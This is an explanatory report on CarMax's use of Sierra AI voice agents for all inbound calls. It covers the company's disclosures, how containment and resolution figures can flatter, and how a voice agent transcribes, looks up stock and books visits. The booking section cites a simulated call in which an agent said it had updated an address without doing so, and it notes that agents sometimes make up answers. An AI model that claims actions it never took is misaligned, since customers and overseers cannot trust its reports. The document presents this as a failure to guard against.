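# CarMax's use of AI voice agents for all inbound customer calls

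## CarMax, its customer calls and AI voice agents

Anyone who phones CarMax, the largest used-car retailer in the United States, now first reaches an AI voice agent, which is software that talks with callers and can look things up or take actions for them. The agents went live in May 2026, according to a CarMax press release (2026). In the company's 29 September *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Keith Barr said they answer 100% of inbound calls. They handle simple questions, such as when a store opens or whether a car is still for sale, and pass the rest to employees. CarMax was still working on letting them book appraisals, visits and test drives as of 6 October, according to PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026).

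### The company and its fixed prices

CarMax began in 1993 as a single store in Richmond, Virginia, owned by the electronics chain Circuit City, and became an independent company in 2002. According to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), CarMax had 256 stores and 27,796 employees at the end of February 2026. In the preceding twelve months, it sold 780,684 used cars to the public and 538,203 to dealers at its own auctions. It reported revenue of $26 billion for the year, but the market is fragmented, and the company estimates its share of all sales of cars up to ten years old at 3.6%.

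CarMax's selling point has always been the fixed price. Customers pay the listed price, with no haggling. CarMax also keeps the parts of a deal separate, so a buyer can turn down the loan or the extended service plan without changing the price of the car. Salespeople in the stores generally earn the same amount for every car they sell, whatever it costs and however the customer finances it.

Because CarMax sets one price for each car and stores it in a database, software with no sales skill can answer some of its callers' questions. At a dealership that bargains, a caller who asks what a car costs is opening a negotiation, so the dealer has good reason to want a salesperson on the line.

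### Why people phone about a used car

According to CarMax's survey data for the year to February 2026, about 94% of buyers had visited the company online before they bought. Its website and app draw an average of 37 million visits a month. So a typical caller has probably already seen the car online and is phoning with a question the listing did not answer.

Callers will often want to know whether a car is still there. A shop that sells televisions has a stack of identical boxes behind each model on display. Every used car, by contrast, is an individual SKU (a stock-keeping unit, the code a retailer gives to each distinct product), as Barr put it, according to PYMNTS. When one sells, no identical car replaces it. CarMax had about 61,000 cars ready for sale at the end of February, or about four weeks' stock based on its yearly sales. The average store sells around eight cars a day. A car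 that a customer liked on Monday evening may well be gone by Saturday.

On request, CarMax will transfer almost any car in its national stock to the customer's local store, and it did so for about 38% of the cars it sold that year. In CarMax's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Barr put the total number of transfers, for all reasons, at more than 2 million a year. While a car is in transit or on hold for one customer, nobody else can reserve it on the website. Someone who wants that car therefore has a reason to call to ask when it will arrive or whether the other buyer has dropped out.

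The other main reason customers call is that much of the business still takes place on the lot. CarMax bought about 1.1 million cars from consumers and dealers in the last fiscal year. It appraises cars in person for free and makes a written offer that stands for seven days, whether or not the owner buys anything. It also makes instant offers online, so an owner can get a first figure without calling or visiting. Barr told investors in June that buyers have a strong desire to "see, touch, and test drive" a car they will live with for years. The average price, $27,623 in the quarter to August, helps explain why. Bryan Ennis, a CarMax vice president, similarly told Salesforce, the business-software company, that customers want to sit in the car before they own it. Arranging a visit involves setting a time and place and making sure the car is there, which takes more than looking up a fact in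 a database. The booking functions that CarMax is adding therefore matter more than the answers about opening hours.

### Who answered before

At the stores, service operators handled part of the phone work. CarMax's *Service Operator* (2025), a job advertisement for Louisville, Kentucky, lists answering all incoming calls to the service department among the duties. The operator answers basic questions, books service appointments, transfers callers to the right person and takes written messages when that person is unavailable. The operator also calls customers to remind them of appointments and tell them when special-order parts have arrived. CarMax advertised the same duties at its store in Oak Lawn, Illinois. The stores also had 2,915 sales associates in February 2026, who work mostly on commission and deal with customers in person.

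It is unclear whether the AI voice agents have taken over the service operator's calls. The headline of CarMax's August press release refers to inbound *sales* calls, whereas Barr's 100% figure covered calls to the stores, with no exception for the repair desk.

The rest of the phone work went to the customer experience centers (CECs), offices whose associates help customers by phone and online. CarMax opened one in Atlanta in December 2018. Retail TouchPoints' *How CarMax Is Bridging The Online-Offline Gap In Used Car Retailing* describes its purpose as letting people get advice, and even buy a car, without visiting a dealership. They could test drive the car in their own neighborhood.

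CarMax's customer experience consultants do work that is close to selling. The recruitment page *Customer Experience Consultant* describes the role as a link between what a customer does at home and what happens in the store, and the first duties it mentions are answering sales leads and inquiries. An advertisement for the Dallas center adds that consultants talk to inbound customers by phone and online to find out what they want from their next car. According to an advertisement for remote staff, consultants use their knowledge of the stock to suggest cars, take customers through the appraisal of their old car, arrange the finance application and schedule delivery. Consultants have sales targets, and in some states they need a car salesperson's license.

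Virginia Business' *Fortune 500 retailer CarMax lays off 350 employees* (2025) reported the loss of about 350 CEC jobs. Four months later, in February 2026, the CECs had 879 sales associates. CarMax pays them by the hour, with bonuses based on how well they move customers towards a purchase or a sale. Answering routine questions, such as when a store closes, does little to earn those bonuses. The company's technology chief, Shamim Mohammad, says that the AI frees associates for the bigger decisions in car shopping, which is at least consistent with how CarMax already pays them.

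### Phone menus, chatbots and voice agents

Companies have automated their phone lines for decades, usually with a phone menu that asks the caller to press a key or say a set word. The company sets the options in advance, and the caller has to work out which one fits. A caller might want to know whether the blue pickup he saw last night is still in stock, and whether he could sell his old car on the same trip. If the menu offers "buying" and "selling", he has to pick one, even though he wants to do both. With an AI voice agent, he can ask both questions in his own words. The agent may ask which store he means, then check the pickup and either answer him or connect him with an associate. CarMax emphasizes these clarifying questions in its description of the Sierra agents.

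CarMax has also had a chatbot for years. Skye, which is separate from the phone agents, is a virtual assistant available around the clock on the company's website and in its app. In a 2023 earnings call that Insider Monkey published, a CarMax executive said Skye had kept "a good amount of calls" from the CECs by handling loan pre-qualification, car transfers and appointments. By the fall of 2025, CIO Dive reported, CarMax had Skye 2.0, an "agentic" version, meaning one that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

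Appointments are on that 2023 list, but three years later the phone agents still don't handle them. Booking is harder by speech than on a website, where customers can pick a free slot from a calendar and see if they have mistyped a name. On the phone, all the details are spoken, and if the caller or the software mishears a date, the customer can end up making a wasted trip.

Much of the AI in call centers makes suggestions to employees, who decide whether to use them. CarMax has used this kind of AI too. Cresta, a company that sells AI for contact centers, describes a pilot in which its software supported CEC associates during written chats with customers. Salesforce describes a system at CarMax that suggests a next step to the associate, and another that routes incoming text messages to the right team. An associate can ignore a wrong suggestion without the customer ever knowing about it.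 An AI voice agent speaks to the caller with no employee in between, so the caller hears any mistakes it makes.

### Sierra

CarMax got its phone agents from an outside supplier, Sierra, which sells a platform on which businesses set up AI agents to deal with their customers by phone and through other channels. Bret Taylor, who co-founded Sierra, is its chief executive. Sierra's description of itself at the end of CarMax's press release says it works with 40% of the Fortune 50 (the fifty largest US companies by revenue) and a third of the world's leading banks, and names Gap, Rocket Mortgage, SoFi, Sutter Health and Wayfair. "Works with" could mean anything from a small trial to handling a company's whole phone line. The list does show that Sierra does not specialize in cars. It includes a clothing chain and a hospital group, which resemble CarMax mainly in having many customers with questions.

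### Four terms for what happens to a call

Four words come up whenever companies discuss automated calls, and the last two are easy to confuse. The calls in this part are invented.

*Routing* means working out where a call should go and sending it there. For example, when a customer calls the Richmond store about a car in Charlotte, the agent asks which car she means, checks where it is, and connects her to a CEC associate who can arrange the car's transfer.

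A *handoff* is the transfer of a call from the AI voice agent to an associate. For example, a customer asks whether he could get a loan after a recent bankruptcy, and the agent transfers him because it should not answer that question. If the agent also passes on his name, the car and the question, the associate can start with the loan. Otherwise the customer has to start over, an annoyance that Taylor promises CarMax's customers they will avoid.

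The *containment rate* is the share of calls that end without reaching a person. A call counts as contained if the caller asks when the store closes on Saturday, hears the answer and hangs up, but also if the caller asks three times for a salesperson, gets another question each time and gives up.

The *resolution rate* is the share of calls in which the caller's need was met, however the company defines that. The call from the man who gave up was not resolved, but the call from the man with the bankruptcy was, provided the associate told him what he needed to know, even though it was not contained.

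Suppose a store gets 100 calls in a day. The AI agent handles 50 without transferring them, and 40 of those callers get what they wanted while 10 give up. The other 50 calls go to associates, who resolve 45. Containment is 50%. The company could accurately report resolution as 85% if it counts every call, 80% if it counts only the calls the agent kept, or 40% if it divides the calls the agent resolved alone by all calls.

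The two rates can also move in opposite directions. If the company makes it harder to reach a person, ten more callers might give up before the handoff, including nine whom an associate would have helped. Containment would rise to 60%, which looks like progress and saves wages, but resolution across all calls would fall from 85% to 76%.

Resolution is also harder to measure than containment. The phone system records whether a person picked up, but to learn whether the caller was satisfied, a company has to run a survey that most people skip, check who calls back within a few days, or assess the call transcript, often with other software. In August, CarMax announced an increase in "call resolution", the more demanding term, but gave neither a figure nor a definition.

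## What CarMax has said about the rollout and its results

CarMax has said little about how well its phone agents work. In August it reported that more calls were ending with the caller's question resolved. In September it said that the agents answer 100% of calls. In November, according to one summary, it said that early tests of AI agents had improved conversion, meaning that more interested customers went on to buy. The 100% is the only figure in these statements, and it doesn't measure how well the calls go.

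### From May to August

Keith Barr became CarMax's chief executive on March 16, and the agents went live in May. In June, Quartz (2026) listed the rollout of an "AI-powered call agent" and a website refresh among the early moves from Barr's review of the business. CarMax issued a press release about the agents seven weeks later.

Barr had taken over a company in some trouble. CBT News reported in June that profit had dropped for the fourth quarter in a row. With its results on June 17, CarMax published a four-part strategy, which it has since named Shift into GEAR. The letters stand for a great offering (good cars at competitive prices), an easy experience, adding value (earning more from the loans and protection plans that go with each car) and running lean. The phone agents fall under "easy experience", where CarMax promised to connect its digital tools better with its stores so that more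 customers buy and more of them are satisfied.

On August 6, CarMax announced its work with Sierra and said customers now get to the right place or person "faster and more consistently", at any hour and call volume. At that point, the agents were answering common questions and transferring callers. CarMax was still working on what it called appointment management. The term suggests that callers will eventually be able to move or cancel appointments as well as book them.

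CarMax did not say what share of its calls the agents were taking in August, or how much faster callers got through. The agents can answer at any hour, but CarMax did not explain what happens when a caller has a question that only an associate can answer and the associates have gone home.

### The September earnings call

On September 29, Barr told investors that CarMax had "scaled AI voice technology to 100%" of calls to its stores and customer experience centers. Barr listed this among the achievements of the June-to-August quarter, so the agents probably started with only some of the calls in May and took on the rest over the summer. CarMax has not published the stages of that expansion.

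Barr presented the agents as an improvement in service, discussing them under the "easy experience" heading with a redesigned web page for each car, not in the remarks on cutting costs. Barr then said that the quarter's enhancements, which included both the agents and the web page, had "supported sales conversion". This was the closest CarMax came on the call to claiming that the agents help sell cars.

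Barr mentioned the agents once more, telling an analyst that CarMax's "agentic voice call center" was "handling 100%" of calls. Taken literally, that overstates what the agents do. They answer every call, but Barr said in prepared remarks that customers either resolve their inquiry with the AI or go through to an associate.

Ten analysts asked questions that morning, and none asked how the phone agents were performing. Nobody from CarMax mentioned booking.

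### Barr's argument about the sale

PYMNTS ran the news under the headline that CarMax lets AI take the call but not the sale, and supported it with Barr's remark that every used car is an individual SKU. On the September call, however, Barr was talking about a different kind of AI. Daniela Haigian of Morgan Stanley had asked how CarMax would fare once consumers have their own AI agents to search for and compare cars. Barr replied that such tools would really help people work out which vehicle meets their needs. But he thought it would be "really difficult" for AI to hurt the used-car industry when it comes to the transaction, because every vehicle is different, and that makers and sellers of packaged consumer goods would feel the effects sooner.

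Barr did not explain the reasoning, but it is probably that used cars are harder for a shopping agent to compare than household goods. Boxes of the same detergent are identical, so an agent only has to find and order the cheapest one, and a bad order costs a few dollars. Two five-year-old sedans of the same model differ in mileage, wear, accident history and the way they drive. An agent can read both listings but can't inspect the cars for problems such as the smell of cigarette smoke.

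This argument applies better to inspecting a car than to paying for one. If every car is different, comparing them is tedious, which is a good reason to let software do it. CarMax already encourages this with its app inside ChatGPT, which PYMNTS reports shows shoppers more than 45,000 vehicles. Once the customer has chosen a car, CarMax's fixed price leaves nothing to negotiate, so an AI agent could in principle place the order. The obstacle is the customer's wish to see the car first, which Barr had stressed in June.

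There is some evidence for that wish. According to Quartr's *CarMax Strategic Update summary* (2026), more than 90% of CarMax's customers complete part of the purchase in a store, and more than 60% plan to combine online and in-person steps. The 90% figure may include people who did everything else online and only came in to collect the car. Both figures describe how people shop now, when few have an AI agent that can buy a car.

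None of this limits what CarMax's own phone agents may do. CarMax can't control the software its customers use, but it decides whether its phone line may discuss a trade-in or start a loan application. So far it has announced plans only for appointments, though Barr did not rule out other uses in September.

### October, November and booking

The PYMNTS report of October 6 brought together what CarMax had said in August and September. Booking had not yet launched. The agents had already been answering calls for about five months, though the article's date can make the rollout look like October news.

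CarMax held its Strategic Update, a 90-minute webcast for investors, on November 3. According to Quartr's summary, CarMax aims to save hundreds of dollars per car on reconditioning and transport by its 2030 fiscal year and use the savings to lower prices. It also wants its own finance arm to finance half of its sales, up from about 41% in the summer. On AI, Quartr reports only that agents support customers and associates, and that early tests show improved conversion and efficiency. The summary gives no rates and does not mention a launch of booking by phone.

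That is thin evidence, because software compiled the summary from the event's transcript, report and slides, and may have left out a detail. It is also unclear which agents CarMax was testing. "Early tests" is an odd way to describe a phone system that already answers every call. The phrase would better fit a new function, the tools that help associates, or a new version of Skye, the website assistant.

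As of early December, CarMax does not appear to have announced that callers can book through the phone agents, four months after it said it was working on this. It may have begun an unannounced trial in a few stores. But CarMax told investors that the agents handle 100% of inbound calls, so it would probably also tell them about booking, which is the more impressive achievement. Its next scheduled opportunity is December 17, when CarMax (2026) reports its results for the quarter to November.

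CarMax's other plans from November include faster transfers between stores and having reserved cars ready when customers arrive. These plans may affect how useful phone booking is, because a customer who comes in for a correctly booked test drive still wastes the trip if the car hasn't arrived from another store.

### Better resolution, by an unknown amount

In its August release, CarMax said that call resolution had gone up since launch and the rate of unresolved calls had come down. This is the only claim it has made about how the calls turn out. The two changes may well be the same result, because if every call counts as either resolved or unresolved, a rise in the first share is a fall in the second. They differ only if CarMax has a third category, such as calls that the agent transferred and could no longer track.

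CarMax's comparison is also unclear. "Since launch" could mean that the agents do better than whatever answered the phones before May, or that they did better in July than in their first weeks, when they were presumably at their worst. The second would be ordinary progress for new software, and the agents might still have been worse in July than what they replaced.

It is also unclear which calls CarMax counted. Its headline in August was about inbound sales calls, and the agents may not yet have been taking all of those. If CarMax started them on the easiest calls, their early results would look better than their current ones. A fair test would randomly assign similar calls to the agents or the old system over the same weeks. CarMax could have run that test while the agents were taking only some of the calls, but it has not said whether it did.

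The mix of calls can change too. Barr said in September that CarMax wants to transfer fewer cars between locations over time and is testing how it handles holds. Fewer transfers and holds would mean fewer calls asking where a car is. The resolution rate would rise or fall depending on how well the agents handle that question, even if the agents stayed the same.

Later statements have not supplied the missing information. In September, Barr said the technology lets customers resolve inquiries quickly, but he did not say how many do. The November summary covers conversion and efficiency instead. Sierra, as the supplier, would be expected to publish its best figures on its own website, but its page about the deployment repeats CarMax's announcement and adds no figures.

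The August claim may still be true. Callers who used to wait on hold to ask when a store closes now get an answer at once, which probably resolves some calls that people used to abandon. But CarMax's wording doesn't show whether the improvement was large or trivial.

### A thousand invented calls

The 100% figure doesn't measure what happens after callers reach the AI voice agent. In an invented example, 1,000 people call CarMax and all of them reach the agent. It answers 400, who hang up satisfied, and passes 450 to associates, who resolve their issues. The other 150 give up while talking to the agent.

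CarMax could truthfully say that it routed 100% of these calls through AI, although the agent resolved only 40% on its own. The containment rate is 55%, which counts both the 400 satisfied callers and the 150 who gave up. The resolution rate across all calls is 85%.

The second and third rows of the table show hypothetical cases in which CarMax changes how readily the agent transfers callers. In the second, the agent keeps asking questions before connecting anyone, and 100 more callers lose patience. In the third, it connects callers as soon as they ask, including 50 whose questions it could have answered.

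| Invented case | Satisfied by the agent | Settled by an associate | Gave up | Routed to AI | Containment | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 450 | 150 | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| Harder to reach a person | 400 | 350 | 250 | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Easier to reach a person | 350 | 600 | 50 | 100% | 40% | 95% |

The routing figure is the same in every row, but containment is highest where the service is worst and lowest where it is best. The best service is also the most expensive, because associates take 600 calls instead of 450.

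The August claim is consistent with the example. If the old phone system resolved 800 out of 1,000 calls, the resolution rate rose from 80% to 85% and the unresolved rate fell from 20% to 15%. CarMax's claim would also be true if the old system had resolved 849.

Even the 85% depends on how CarMax counts. If 100 of the 150 people who gave up call again the next day and get what they need, CarMax has received 1,100 calls from 1,000 people. It has resolved 86% of the calls and helped 95% of the people, but only 85% of the people on their first call. A company that wants to look good would report the 95%, which includes the 100 people who had to call twice.

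Or suppose the agent told 20 of its 400 satisfied callers that a car was available when it had sold that morning. A survey at the end of the call would have recorded them as happy, because they didn't learn of the mistake until they got to the store. Removing those 20 lowers the resolution rate from 85% to 83%, but CarMax would find this out only by comparing the agent's answers with what was actually in stock.

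### What drove the summer's sales

In the agents' first full quarter, CarMax's sales rose 19% to $7.9 billion, and earnings per share rose 81% to $1.16. Comparable used-car sales, which exclude the effect of new stores, grew 13% by number of cars, while Barr said the wider market was flat to slightly down. Too many other things changed in the same months to tell whether the phone agents contributed to these results.

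A change in how other dealers advertise prices makes it especially hard to measure the phone agents' effect on CarMax's sales. Some dealers had left mandatory fees out of their advertised prices. A car listed at $20,000 with $600 added at the desk would look cheaper than a $20,400 car at CarMax, though the buyer would pay more. Barr said that in March the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sent letters to about 97 companies announcing that it would enforce its guidelines on such pricing. Dealers began to comply in May, the month the phone agents went live, so a simple comparison of CarMax's sales before and after May can't separate the agents' effect from the FTC's.

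Enrique Mayor-Mora, CarMax's chief financial officer, estimated that about half of the 13% growth came from the FTC's enforcement and the other half from things CarMax controls: lower costs, thinner margins, better pricing software and improvements to the customer experience. Those improvements include the phone agents and the redesigned car page, but how much the agents contributed to that second half, about 6.5 percentage points, is unknown.

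Price seems to have mattered most, and Barr said so in the opening remarks. StockStory's *KMX Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) also reports that management credited competitive pricing and efficiency. CarMax accepted $111 less gross profit on each used car than a year earlier. It also shortened its warranty from 90 days to 30 and passed the saving on to customers. The share of its cars that the listings site Cars.com rates as great deals more than doubled. The average selling price still rose by $1,630 because CarMax sold more of the newer, more expensive cars. The comparison was also with a poor summer a year earlier, when same-store sales fell 7.1%, according to StockStory.

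The voice agents had even less to do with the jump in profit. Matthews (2026) points out in *CarMax Now Makes $111 Less on Each Car and $116 More* that CarMax more than made up for the thinner margin on each car with service plans and its repair shops. It had redesigned its protection plans to make them more affordable and added one that covers wheels, tires and dents. Income from its finance arm rose 32%, mainly because it set aside $29 million less for bad loans. CarMax also recorded $15 million more in other income, mostly paper gains on a few investments.

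Visits to the website fell by a couple of points, but more customers engaged with CarMax, and more of those went on to buy. Good phone service could produce that pattern, since someone who learns in 30 seconds that a car is still available is more likely to drive over than someone who gives up on hold. But lower prices or a clearer web page would do the same, and Barr credited the marketing team with attracting better prospects.

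CarMax's total overhead rose by 4.6%, but it sold 15% more vehicles, including those it sold to dealers, so overhead per vehicle fell by 9%. CarMax had also cut its workforce, as Zulovich (2026) notes in *CarMax rebounds in Q2 while installing 2 new execs*. These figures therefore don't show whether the AI saved labor.

The agents could still be worth having. CarMax's figures imply it sold about 228,000 used cars to the public in the quarter. If the agents raised that number by 1%, they would have added about 2,300 sales and nearly $5 million in gross profit, not counting income from loans or protection plans. Nobody could separate an effect of that size from the many other causes of the 13% growth.

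CarMax itself may be able to separate the agents' effect from those of the FTC's enforcement and the new pricing software. If some stores got the agents in May and others in July, it could compare the two groups over the weeks in between, when the other two changes affected both alike. The early tests in the November summary may have been comparisons of this kind, but CarMax has not published the results.

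## How an AI voice agent handles a call to a car store

Each time a caller stops talking, an AI voice agent has a couple of seconds to turn the speech into words, work out the request, look up the facts and start a reply. An error at any step can leave the call unresolved, and sometimes the caller doesn't notice until she reaches the store.

In this invented example, Kristin Meyer phones a used-car store on Thursday evening about a blue Honda CR-V, a small SUV, that she saw on its website. She wants to know whether it is still available and, if so, to test-drive it on Saturday morning. The example doesn't use CarMax because its agents don't yet book test drives.

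Most of CarMax's setup is not public. Neither CarMax nor Sierra has said which AI models the agents run on, how they connect to CarMax's stock records, how current those records are, how long callers wait for a reply, what triggers a transfer, or what the associate sees when the call arrives. Sierra has published a good deal about what its voice platform can do, but not about which parts CarMax uses.

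### Turning speech into text

A voice agent is usually a chain of separate programs. A speech recognizer transcribes what the caller says, a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) processes the text and writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. An agent can instead use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. This model does the same work, but its steps are harder to observe than the chain's.

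Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a chain and timed its parts in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a guide from Salesforce's research arm. Their speech recognizer receives sound in 20-millisecond slices. It sends back provisional text, revises it as more sound arrives, and then produces a final version for the language model.

Names and numbers are the hardest parts of a call to transcribe. A speech recognizer can transcribe "Kristin" as "Kirsten" or "Kristen", and "fourteen thousand miles" as "forty thousand". The rest of a sentence often helps it identify an ordinary word, but doesn't show how a caller spells her name.

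Calls to a car store are full of prices and mileages, and an overall error rate can hide how often a voice agent mishears them. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested two chains and GPT-Live, a single model from OpenAI, on the same recorded lines of a trucker haggling over a freight rate. The chains got 5% to 6% of all words wrong, but about 13% of the sums of money. GPT-Live got 1.5% of words and 2.9% of sums wrong. One person recorded all the speech, and the test did not use a real phone line, so the rates for a car store's callers could be quite different.

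Transcription services also differ in accuracy and speed, and none is best at both. In *μ-Bench*, Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues compared five services on 250 real customer service calls in five languages. Google's was the most accurate but among the slowest. Deepgram's was nearly eight times as fast, by median, but less accurate across the languages. The researchers counted only errors that change the meaning, because the ordinary word error rate counts a dropped "uh" the same as a wrong digit in a phone number.

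Sierra sends the same audio to several speech recognizers at once and combines their results. According to Sierra's *Voice AI is only as good as what it hears*, this produces about 25% fewer meaning-changing errors than the best single service on the company's own test. Sierra also gives the recognizers details that the caller is likely to mention, such as the name on the customer's record. For its financial services agents, this raised the rate at which callers' details passed verification by over 25%.

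Meyer may have no record if she has never dealt with the store. The store could give the speech recognizer a list of the models in stock instead, which would help with "CR-V" but not with "Meyer". The agent can ask her to spell her name, but that may fail too. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated customer service calls from Sierra and Princeton, found that agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. It is safer not to ask for details the agent can get another way. The phone system usually has the number she is calling from, so the agent can read it back and ask whether it is the best one to use.

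### Judging when the caller has finished

Meyer says, "Hi, I'm calling about a blue CR-V," pauses, and adds, "the one on your website." If the agent starts talking during the pause, it cuts her off and may search for the wrong car. If it waits too long after she has finished, she may wonder whether the line is dead.

The simplest way for an agent to decide that a caller has finished is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but no length works well. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, found that the median pause in the middle of a speaker's turn lasted half a second. An agent with a fixed timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of these pauses. Popoca Moran and colleagues note that when people talk to each other, the most common gap between turns is at most a fifth of a second.

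Better detectors also use the words or the sound of the voice. A caller who says "I'm calling about a" and pauses clearly hasn't finished, however long the pause. In the Turkish study, a model trained to judge the text saved only about a tenth of a second at the same rate of interruptions. Sierra trained its own detector on noisy calls with several people talking. Sierra's *Engineering low-latency voice agents* reports that this detector saves hundreds of milliseconds compared with standard ones, but does not report how often the detector interrupts callers.

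A detector can also wait too long after the speaker finishes. One of the two chains that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested usually took about 0.6 seconds to detect that the speaker was done. But in 31% of its replies, it wrongly predicted that more speech was coming and waited 2.5 seconds.

The agent also has to judge when to stop talking. It should stop if Meyer says "wait, not that one" but carry on if she says "uh-huh". With their default settings, both chains in the Spanish test stopped at almost every "uh-huh". An early version of Sierra's agents sometimes stopped for a television, or for a caller telling the dog to be quiet, according to Sierra's *Building more human voice experiences*. Sierra then added noise reduction, detection of other speakers and a check on what the words mean in context.

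### Working out which car

The language model now has to turn the line of text into a database search: make Honda, model CR-V, color blue, at the store she called. Suppose the search finds three CR-Vs, two of them blue. One is a 2021 model with 40,000 miles, and the other is a 2023 model with 14,000.

To find out which one she means, the agent should ask "The 2021 or the 2023?" because the two answers sound different. If it asks about the mileage instead, it may confuse "fourteen" and "forty".

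An agent can transcribe every word correctly and still get the call wrong by picking one of the cars without asking. In the simulated calls, Ray and colleagues studied failures on tasks that AI models could do in writing, or on a clean line, but not under harder conditions. Reviewers attributed 77 of the 91 failures to the agent. Of those, 29 were reasoning errors and 26 were transcription errors. In another 12, the agent made something up, and in the remaining 10 it stopped responding or ran out of time. Some agents did one part of a request and left the rest undone, which could happen on Meyer's call because she wants both an answer about the car and a time on Saturday.

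The language model can also catch some of the recognizer's mistakes. In Sierra's example, a bank customer asks to "check my balance" and the recognizer outputs "chicken salad". The model can work out the right phrase because the call is to a bank. Context like this doesn't help it tell 14,000 miles from 40,000, since both are ordinary mileages for a used car.

Sierra's agents divide this work among at least 15 models, according to Sierra's *Constellation of models*. Fast models do simple jobs such as checking stock, and others handle long policies or classify suspicious behavior. If one supplier's model slows down or fails, the platform switches to an equivalent model from another supplier.

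### Checking the stock

A language model's training doesn't include a store's current inventory, so the agent has to look it up with a tool call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text. The model then either makes another request or replies to the caller. Qiu and colleagues use this loop for a fictional hospital receptionist with five tools, including one that checks for free appointments and one that books them. The model has to check before it books, because the booking depends on which appointments are free.

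Lookups are slow for a conversation. In the Spanish test, replies with a tool call took about one second longer in all three systems.

An agent can hide the delay by starting the search before the caller has finished speaking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a program that monitors the provisional transcript and launches the lookup the caller seems to need. If the guess is wrong, the language model makes the request in the usual way. Sierra's agents can also begin searching mid-sentence, and they load a known customer's orders as soon as the customer calls. In the example call, the search could start as soon as Meyer says "CR-V".

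The lookup can also work correctly and still return an outdated answer. Suppose another customer bought the 2023 CR-V at 5:40, Meyer calls at 6:00, and the agent searches a copy of the stock list that the store refreshes every hour. The agent tells her the car is available because the list still shows it, so checking the reply against the list would not reveal the mistake.

To keep the agent from relying on outdated inventory data, the store has to let it search the live record, or at least see when its copy was last refreshed. When a caller asks whether a car is in stock, the agent should also say if it is on hold or in transit. The agent should check again just before booking, since a car can sell during the call.

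### Composing and speaking the answer

Once the agent has the right record, it can tell Meyer that the 2023 CR-V is at the store. Suppose she then asks whether the car has heated seats, and the record has no information about seats. Language models produce likely text, so if many CR-Vs have heated seats, the agent may guess "yes, it does." It would say this in the same confident voice, so Meyer couldn't tell which answer came from the record and which was a guess.

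Developers usually instruct the model to rely only on what the lookup returned, and to offer an associate's help with anything else. Because models sometimes ignore instructions, many developers add a second check. Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* describes "supervisors", other AI models that check each reply against facts and company policy while the agent is producing it, and can correct the agent or bring in a person. Sierra warns that an agent that makes something up once in ten thousand times will do so daily at high volume.

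The synthesizer starts speaking before the model finishes its reply. In the Salesforce chain, a small program collects the model's words into a sentence, sends it to the synthesizer, and collects the next sentence while the caller listens to the first. The program has to recognize that the period in "Dr." doesn't end a sentence. Sierra also stores audio of common phrases, such as greetings, so they play immediately. Speaking early leaves the supervisors less time, though, because Meyer may hear the first sentence before the model has written the second.

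### Saving the booking

Meyer asks for ten o'clock on Saturday. So far, the agent has only read records, and it could fix a mistake by searching again. A booking changes a record that the store's employees will act on. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *commitment boundary*, the point at which an interpretation that the software could still revise becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that another system can carry out.

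The methods that make lookups fast are risky for actions that change records, such as bookings. If the agent starts a search when Meyer says "Saturday" and she continues "no, sorry, Sunday", it has wasted one search. An early booking would put a wrong appointment in the calendar, which staff or software would then have to remove.

The agent must also get more details right to make a booking. It needs only the car and the store to answer the question about stock, but a booking also requires the day, the time, her name and her phone number. If it got each detail right 98% of the time (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, it would get both details right in 96% of stock questions and all six right in 89% of bookings. The gap would be wider if the agent were worse at names and numbers than at ordinary words.

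The agent may also mistake acknowledgment for consent. If it offers ten o'clock or half past eleven and Meyer murmurs "okay" to show that she is listening, it may take this as a yes to ten. In the Spanish test, an "ok" spoken over the agent led it to record a deal in 3 of 15 calls with one chain and 2 of 15 with the other, but in none of the 15 with GPT-Live. These numbers are small, but the mistake is easy to make. A full question, such as "Shall I book the blue 2023 CR-V for ten on Saturday?", reduces the risk. The agent should then wait for a clear answer before it sends anything.

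The most deceptive failure occurs when the agent confirms a booking aloud but never saves it. In one of the simulated calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. The language model generates a confirmation like any other sentence, so the confirmation doesn't guarantee that the booking was saved. Developers can prevent this failure by having the software withhold the confirmation until the booking system returns a reference number.

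Xu and colleagues stress that an agent must do more than send the request. The agent, or the software around it, then has to read the record, compare it with what the caller wanted, fix any difference and tell her the result. Sierra's *What is voice AI?*, a guide for companies choosing a voice agent, likewise counts an agent as failing if it reports a task as complete without a verified event.

Sometimes the connection drops after the software sends the request but before a reply arrives, so it can't tell whether the booking went through. If it tries again, Meyer may end up with two appointments, and if it doesn't, she may have none. A common solution is to give each request its own number, so the booking system can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Sierra's guide advises companies to break the connection on purpose before, during and after a change, and see what the agent does.

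An agent that gives Meyer the wrong closing time can waste her trip too. But after a false booking, she is also unlikely to call again to ask whether the car is there, because she thinks she has an appointment. If the store sets a car aside for the wrong person or the wrong day, another buyer may lose the chance to see it.

A reminder before the visit can catch some of these errors. OpenAI (2026) describes AI agents at Cars24, a used-car seller based in India, that book test drives, contact customers before the visit to confirm it, and suggest other cars if they have changed their minds. A text message right after the call would also help, because Meyer could see the car, date and time in writing.

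### Passing the call to an associate

Before she hangs up, Meyer says she wants to sell her old car and asks whether the engine warning light being on would lower the offer. That depends on the car, so the agent should pass her to someone who handles appraisals.

The agent could easily choose the wrong desk. The caller wants a price, but "engine warning light" sounds like a repair, and an agent that matches words to departments would send her to the service desk. The agent can check with one question, such as "Is this about selling the car, or getting it repaired?"

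Sierra has offered this kind of automatic sorting since it launched its voice product in October 2024. Sierra said then that its agents classify what the caller wants, route the call to a team with the right skills and write a summary for the employee who picks up. The agents can work before or after a company's existing phone menu.

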